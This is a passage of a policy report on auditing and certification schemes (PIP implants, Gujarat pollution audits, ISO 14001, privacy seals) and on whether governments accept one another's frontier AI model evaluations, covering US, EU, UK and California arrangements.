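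ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers that audit these systems. It adds to the general rules for management-system certifiers, with requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they must spend on an audit, among other things. EA (2026) reports that in November 2025 its members made the standard mandatory for accrediting such certifiers. APAC (2026) also lists AI management systems among accredited fields. The pyramid therefore already covers one kind of AI certificate, although neither standard sets a test that a model must pass.

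Suppose a developer's procedure requires it to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that the developer has assigned the task, kept the results and followed its own rules for responding to them. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the test or judge whether better elicitation would have revealed a more dangerous capability. The developer could keep its certificate even if the model gave real help with such a weapon, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

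Management-system certificates and frontier evaluations also differ in timing. The certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, 20 months before it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Such a certificate can remain valid while the company replaces every model it had at the first audit. That makes sense for a certificate about management, but a government that wants to know what the newest model can do needs a frontier evaluation.

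### What one certificate did for PIP

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can happen when an auditor checks a manufacturer's system but never tests its product. EU law required PIP to get a certificate from a notified body, an assessor that a national government has designated to check products under EU rules. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. The certificate allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its breast implants and sell them throughout the EU. Other member states could ban an implant they found dangerous, but they couldn't require a second assessment before allowing its sale.

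PIP submitted a design that used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid the evidence before auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records, which might have shown the purchases of industrial silicone, and never had an implant tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women in more than 60 countries had received PIP implants.

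In 2000 the FDA inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent it a warning letter about serious manufacturing failures. The letter concerned a different product and didn't mention industrial silicone, but it was still a reason to look harder at the factory. European regulators kept relying on the German certificate for another decade.

A French criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. TÜV Rheinland's responsibility was harder to settle, since PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

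The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies' role is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. The claimant, Schmitt, lost in Germany that June. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest court overturned that judgment in 2018, and an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021. Patients' rights therefore varied by country, even though the same certificate had given PIP access to all of those markets.

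In 2013, while the court cases were still under way, the European Commission recommended unannounced audits and introduced joint assessments, in which experts from other countries and the Commission help examine a notified body. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory. At least once every five years, a notified body must visit the factory of a manufacturer like PIP without warning and test a sample of its devices, or have someone test them. These tests supplement the audit of procedures with a check that doesn't depend on paperwork, as proficiency testing does for laboratories.

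Closer scrutiny caused delays, because notified bodies had to qualify again under the new regulation and too few did so in time to reassess all the devices already on sale. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to move to the new rules.

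## Does certification change what organisations do?

PIP held its certificate for years while it filled implants with industrial silicone. A single fraud can't show how many certified firms break the rules, or whether the honest ones behave better because of the certificate. To find out, researchers compare large numbers of certified and uncertified firms. Certified firms often look better, but that may be because better firms choose to certify, because certification improves them, or because auditors record better results than the facts warrant.

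### One gap, three possible causes

Suppose 40 of the 100 firms in an industry comply with a pollution limit and 60 don't. A certification scheme opens, and 30 of the compliant firms and 10 of the non-compliant ones obtain certificates. Then 30 of the 40 certified firms comply (75%), compared with 10 of the 60 uncertified firms (about 17%). Because of this selection effect, the organisers could truthfully announce that certified firms are more than four times as likely to comply, even though no firm has changed how much it pollutes.

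Suppose a lottery picks the 40 firms that certify, and about 16 of them would comply anyway. If preparing for the audit led another 14 to comply, actual compliance would rise to 30 of the 40, or 75%. But if the auditors wrongly reported those 14 firms as compliant, the scheme's records would also show 75%, while the true figure would still be 40%.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the certificate. Selection is enough for a buyer who only needs a compliant supplier, since in the first example a certificate is good evidence that a firm complies. A government that expects certification to raise standards needs firms to improve. Misreporting helps neither the buyer nor the government.

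Researchers can reduce the selection problem by comparing firms that had similar records before certification, but firms also differ in unrecorded ways, such as how much their managers care. Assigning certification by lottery deals with those differences too. To rule out misreporting, researchers need measurements that don't come from the certifier. Very few studies have both a lottery and independent measurements.

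### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had strict formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, required them to hold relevant degrees, and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an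 audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant in that half, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods.

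In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants stayed under the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of those plants too, so auditors' reports could be compared with actual chimney emissions under both systems.

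The contrast was clearest for particles of dust and soot. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
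|---|---:|---:|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come from better auditors joining the experiment. The auditors were already able to report accurately, and did so once they no longer gained from false reports.

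About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, although the plants' long records of violations suggest those readings were genuine.

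Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% over the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

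Every plant in the experimental half got the whole package, so the lottery can't show which part caused the effect. There are some clues, though. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. When the engineers had recently checked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor also seems to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because auditors realised that anyone could be checked next.

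Two years may be too short to show how people learn to evade a new system. Duflo and colleagues mention that the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with auditors. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no audit, despite the threat of closure, and better auditors can't report on a plant that keeps them out. The researchers estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call both figures tentative.

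Gujarat's audits were compulsory, while most certificates in international schemes are voluntary. But the plants hired and paid their auditors, just as PIP hired and paid TÜV Rheinland. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company chose its own auditor. A public body had also confirmed the competence of the Gujarat auditors who filed false reports.

### Do certified factories pollute less?

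ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. A factory that wants the certificate must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. The standard sets no limit on the factory's emissions. In the standard's early years, setting up such a system and having an outsider audit it could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined whether American factories with the certificate complied better with clean-air law. Of the 3,709 sites in their sample, 151 held the certificate by the end of 2001. For each site, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as out of compliance.

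To deal with selection, they controlled for each site's record in 1995 and 1996, mostly before ISO launched the standard, and for its size, its industry, the number of inspections and the strictness of state rules. They then used a two-step model that estimates how likely each site was to certify and uses that estimate to correct for unmeasured differences between certified and uncertified sites. They concluded that certification cut the share of time sites spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

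Before these adjustments, certified sites were out of compliance only slightly less often than the others (11.4% of the time versus 12.5%). Even this difference is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, and the figure can't be right for both. The estimated effect therefore comes mostly from the model, which implies that certified sites would have done considerably worse than average without certification.

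That is plausible, because sites with spotless records were less likely to certify than sites with mixed ones, and frequently inspected sites were more likely to. Selection may therefore have hidden an improvement here, whereas in the example of the 100 firms it created the appearance of one. But the correction relies partly on the assumption that a site's emissions affect its compliance only through its decision to certify. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. They also report that the result holds without the assumption and in several other models.

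Another weakness is that a site certified late in 2001 counts as certified for the full two years, so some of the good behaviour may have come before certification. The measurements came from regulators, however, which makes misreporting by certifiers a less likely explanation. Regulators might treat certified sites more gently, since all nine interviewed for the study thought well of the standard, but one said that very few would let a certified site pass automatically.

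The same two researchers studied pollution itself in *Covenants with weak swords*. Among more than 3,000 American sites, certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did.

Evidence from Mexico is less encouraging. Potoski and Prakash cite earlier research in which Mexican factories with management practices like those in ISO 14001 reported better compliance with the law. But in data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, regulators later fined certified plants just as often as similar uncertified ones. Plants with recent fines were also more likely to certify, perhaps to repair their reputations. The favourable result relied on factories' own reports and the unfavourable one on regulators' fines, so some of the apparent improvement may have been misreporting. This is only a suspicion, though, because the two studies covered different plants.

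Paper compliance may explain some of the conflicting results. Factories with the same ISO 14001 certificate differ greatly in how fully they implement the standard. Only those that implement it well have better environmental performance than uncertified factories, and when researchers pool all certified factories, the difference from uncertified ones is not significant. A recognition arrangement also treats the two kinds alike, because a foreign authority sees only the certificate. Selection also affects comparisons among certified factories, since a well-run factory may both follow the standard more carefully and pollute less for other reasons.

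In more recent data on 583 listed companies in 46 countries between 2009 and 2018, adopting ISO 14001 was associated with lower carbon emissions relative to a company's size. The association was stronger for companies based in countries where the public cares less about the environment, so certification may add more where companies face little other pressure. This seems to conflict with Potoski and Prakash's warning that a voluntary standard might work only alongside strict regulation, although public concern is not the same as strict regulation.

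Some of the most favourable evidence comes from ISO 9001, the quality standard. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, workforces and payrolls grew faster.

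Auditors don't decide whether a company survives, so misreporting is not a serious worry here, but selection still is. A company may seek the certificate because it plans to expand and its new customers expect one, and matching it with a company of similar size and history doesn't account for those plans. Survival and growth also don't show that the company's products got better, which is mainly what a regulator deciding whether to accept a certificate would want to know.

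### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered from the accidents of careless ones and could do little about it alone.

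The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Companies had to keep reducing their waste but could choose by how much. They assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the results, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

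King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether such gentle pressure worked. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could see how companies behaved before and after the programme began. Membership grew from 130 of these companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

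They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, for each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions, which allowed a fair comparison between, say, a large maker of artificial fibres and a small maker of industrial gases.

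Dirtier companies were more likely to belong. Members had worse scores than other companies in the same branch, and tended to work in dirtier branches. King and Lenox had predicted this, since a company with a poor record has the most to gain from the advice that membership offers and from being able to argue, if it later has an accident, that it was following accepted practice. Members were also larger and better known.

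Members' scores improved more slowly each year than those of non-members, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little power, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The researchers are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

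Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. One possible reason is that campaigners concentrated on companies that had not joined, in which case the programme helped the environment in a way its designers hadn't intended. Another is that members reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, so other causes may also have contributed.

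### Privacy seals and untrustworthy websites

Economists call it adverse selection when careless or dishonest firms are the keenest to get a certificate and the certifier does little to stop them. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for it among websites with privacy seals, including seals issued by TRUSTe, which later became the largest certifier under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules.

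Edelman begins with the condition under which a seal should make a sensible visitor trust a site more:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to be informative, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In the example of the 100 firms, 75% of the compliant firms had certificates and only about 17% of the others did, so the condition held easily and a certificate was useful to a buyer. If the two rates are equal, a visitor learns nothing from the seal. If untrustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal, a visitor should trust a site less for having one.

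Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of popular sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The gap persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, the ones most likely to want a seal. The sample covered more than 500,000 sites, which Edelman judged using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked the computer for spyware.

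TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to obtain certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can improve every site that applies and still certify a worse group than average if the applicants start out bad enough. Edelman's figures compare sites at one time, so they can't show whether certification improved any of them.

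A fairer objection is that the software measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, as long as it told them. But ordinary visitors probably take a seal as a sign of general good behaviour, so the broader measure is the relevant one for them. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

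TRUSTe did little to detect bad behaviour after issuing a seal. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything, and it reportedly revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. Adverse selection is not inevitable, however. A rival programme, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal did identify better sites to a limited extent.

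Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some users never check them and others are slow to learn to ignore them. TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those members had given the seal. Later members of a recognition scheme could benefit in the same way if governments judge the scheme by who joined first.

### Which design features have support

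The evidence is strongest for changing who chooses and pays the auditor, because only that evidence comes from a randomised experiment with independent measurements. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on each other. If the plant can still choose its auditor, occasional repeat checks won't do much, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. If somebody else assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money.

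Research on credit rating agencies, which Duflo and colleagues cite, also suggests that who pays for a judgement affects it. Ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated differed more from those of an investor-paid agency where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Some psychologists argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client, whatever their intentions. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same auditors behaved differently as soon as their incentives changed.

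Honest reports must also lead to consequences, because otherwise a polluter would have no reason to change. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator had a record of punishing plants like them.

The evidence for outside audits in voluntary schemes is weaker. ISO 14001 and Responsible Care both asked companies to improve their environmental management, and ISO 14001, which had outside audits, got better results in the United States. Managers and regulators interviewed by Potoski and Prakash thought the audits discouraged shirking. But the studies of the two schemes looked at different industries, years and outcomes, and the Mexican data show that outside audits don't guarantee better compliance. King and Lenox suspect that a scheme needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders. They studied only Responsible Care, which had no penalties, so their study can't show how much difference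 penalties would have made.

### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, all large and closely watched. Much of the selection problem disappears when a government can examine each one individually. It doesn't need a certificate to find a good developer among thousands of unknown ones, and it can see which developers have stayed out of a voluntary scheme. The privacy seals are therefore a poor guide here, because they were meant to help people judge websites they had never heard of.

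The payment problem is more likely to carry over, and may be worse. An evaluator who offends one frontier developer could lose a large part of the market, whereas an auditor who lost a client in Gujarat could look for another among hundreds of plants. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can work better in concentrated markets, where everyone remembers a careless auditor, but add that American experience shows even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight.

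A central fund that pays evaluators would be easy to set up for so few companies. Assigning evaluators by lottery would be harder, because few organisations can do the work and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems operate. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex settings such as financial auditing, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

Repeat checks would also need adapting. The engineers in Gujarat could arrive unannounced, use the same instruments at the same outlet and expect much the same reading. An AI evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and two evaluators can get different results because one put more effort into elicitation. Paying evaluators by how closely they match a second result could be harmful, because an evaluator who found a dangerous capability would lose money if the second evaluator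 missed it.

Researchers will also find it hard to learn whether any such scheme works. King and Lenox were able to show that Responsible Care had disappointing results only because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable ten-year public record of harm covering both members and non-members. There are also too few developers for half of them to serve as a meaningful comparison group.

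Among the industries in these studies, nuclear power looks most like frontier AI. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considers it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute the contrast with Responsible Care to the industry's small size, regulation that limited competition between its members, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to act against an operator that ignored its peers. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

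There are just as few AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and one that delays a model for safety reasons can lose customers to one that doesn't. Whether a regulator could do what the commission did depends on the jurisdiction. The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers, while Britain's AI Security Institute relies on their consent.

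## Which frontier AI evaluations do governments accept from one another?

As of December 2026, no government has publicly agreed to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. Governments do exchange findings, test models together and compare their frameworks. Official announcements often make this cooperation sound closer to recognition than it is.

Suppose an American government laboratory finds that a new model gives a novice little help in making a dangerous pathogen. If the laboratory sends its report to Japanese officials, it is sharing results, and the officials may ignore them. In joint testing, Japanese evaluators examine the model too. A crosswalk maps one framework to another, for instance by showing that an item in the American framework corresponds to an item in the Japanese one, and officials can write it without testing any model. Legal recognition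 would require a Japanese rule that demands a test for pathogen risks, and another rule under which the American report meets that demand.

A government can recognise a foreign result only if its own law sets a requirement that the result could meet. The American federal government and Britain make pre-release testing voluntary for developers, so they have no legal requirement that a foreign report could meet. British testers could still decide, based on such a report, to skip a test and spend the time on something else.

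| Arrangement | Who tests | Voluntary for developers? | What becomes public | Can a foreign result replace a domestic one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Members, sometimes jointly | Yes | Guidance and some joint findings | No provision for it |
| US federal testing | Government evaluators | Yes | Little since mid-2026 | No domestic requirement to replace |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers, with outsiders if they choose | No | Developers' summaries | No |
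| EU rules for the most powerful models | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | No, though the code of practice is optional | Mostly summaries; fuller reports go to the AI Office | A developer may submit one as evidence, but the AI Office need not accept it |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute | Yes | Some findings | No domestic requirement to replace |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Companies themselves | Yes | What the company chooses | No |
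| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody; companies describe their own practices | Yes | The companies' answers | No |
| China's rules for public AI services | Providers or assessors they hire, with checks by regulators | No | Names of registered services | No provision for it |

### A network without recognition

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network grew out of a statement on AI safety science that governments issued in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Italy and Germany had also signed the statement and were potential members, but the American government announced in September that Kenya would be the last member to join for the time being.

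The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement covering research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. On testing, the members planned to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each member can therefore decide which results to withhold. The statement does not commit members to accept shared results, and it contains no procedure for approving evaluators.

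The Common Criteria arrangement for computer security has both, though it is also non-binding. The AI network's members could not easily have promised as much, because most have no power to regulate AI and so couldn't commit their governments to allowing a model onto their markets. They describe their institutes and offices as technical organisations. The EU is an exception because its AI Office also enforces the AI Act.

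In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits the word "safety". The narrower focus need not hurt the prospects for recognition, since agreed methods made the OECD's chemical safety system work.

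The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started work on methods. It met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published its first best-practice guidance, on automated tests, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, and the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Interpretation is the part a government most needs when it receives someone else's scores, and in 2024 the network's members had said they planned to develop shared approaches to it.

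Members disagree more about how much to share than about whether to share. Canada's institute argued in 2026 for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but also for withholding the details of tests on chemical, biological or cyber dangers, because they could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. That is sensible, but a foreign government would most want to see the evidence for exactly those findings. Close allies can share such details in confidence, but it is harder to see how all ten members could.

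The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting. Two months later, its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, along with rigorous measurement.

### American testing and how little of it is public

The main American tester is a small unit of the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

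In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

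Probably no government has better access than this. But the agreements are between the American government and American companies, and give foreign governments no right to the findings.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several departments to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

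That sequence may help explain why the White House asked two companies in September to withhold their new models from British testers until American testers had finished. If Britain's institute counts as a trusted partner, the sequence puts it second. Whether it counts is unclear from the order, which describes early access for partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention foreign evaluators.

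The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of potential participating companies would know the details. American allies had also been waiting to see the framework. They can hardly accept a test in place of their own without knowing how the tester ran it or what score would have caused concern.

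The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on models' safety had stopped appearing. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that its findings could now be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce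 Department.

The centre still publishes on methods, so "stopped publishing" is a little too strong. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). A foreign government that wants to rely on American findings needs both the methods and the results, and at the moment it is more likely to get the methods.

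A government doesn't need to recognise another country's evaluation of a model it can test itself. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. American evaluators could therefore test it without asking Z.ai or relying on a Chinese certificate. Recognition matters most for models that developers keep on their own computers, and American companies make most of the leading ones.

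The mandate of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) makes reciprocity look unlikely. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. European acceptance of American tests would serve both aims, but accepting European tests in return would help only as a concession in a deal.

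### Promises, state law and bills in Congress

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). By November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

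The accord could still give regulators in Brussels or Seoul a new source of evidence if the six companies hire auditors and let them publish. But these auditors, like those for ISO/IEC 42001, will assess controls rather than what a model can do. Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and others had asked for more intrusive scrutiny in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with independent evaluators working inside every frontier company.

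The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an outside evaluation, so it creates no mandatory test that a foreign laboratory could perform in place of an American one.

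California's law contains something close to recognition, though only within the United States. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which may designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute if that rule is at least as strict. A company that follows the designated federal rule then meets California's reporting requirement. The law has no similar clause for foreign rules or for evaluations.

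Congress may yet create a federal requirement. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. If one passed, the United States would for the first time have a federal test that a British or Japanese test might substitute for.

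### What a developer can reuse in Europe

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to document their attempts to make the model misbehave. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a provider's documents leave doubts, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.

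Most of the detail is in the optional Code of Practice. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Four of its passages affect whether a developer can use a test from elsewhere.

The most useful provision is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but need not duplicate parts of the model's earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". The text doesn't say that the earlier work must have taken place in Europe. A company that tested its model for cyber risks in California in March could presumably rely on that test in a European assessment in May, provided that the model and the risks hadn't changed much.

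The Code also asks for independent outside evaluators. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, developers are exempt if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable search. The evaluators need technical expertise and must protect confidential information. They should get deep access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

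These criteria concern competence and security, and the summary doesn't mention nationality. An American or British government institute might well meet them, and the American one already tests models with their safeguards removed. A developer could therefore try to present a test by either institute to the AI Office as its outside evaluation. However, the developer could submit only what it was allowed to disclose, so classified findings would be of little use to the AI Office.

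The two remaining passages are weaker. One says that developers "may be able to rely on international standards" where those cover the same ground as the Code. The other tells developers to consider information from bodies such as the international network when they list possible risks, if the AI Office has endorsed it for this purpose. This gives the network a small role in a European compliance document, which is to help developers decide which dangers to test for. The passage gives no weight to another member's finding that a model passed.

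A developer can therefore use foreign evidence in the European process, which could save some duplicate work. The AI Office has no duty to accept that evidence, whereas the American telecoms regulator must accept a listed German laboratory's report on a cordless phone. A single foreign test can't be "conclusive evidence of compliance", because even following the whole Code isn't.

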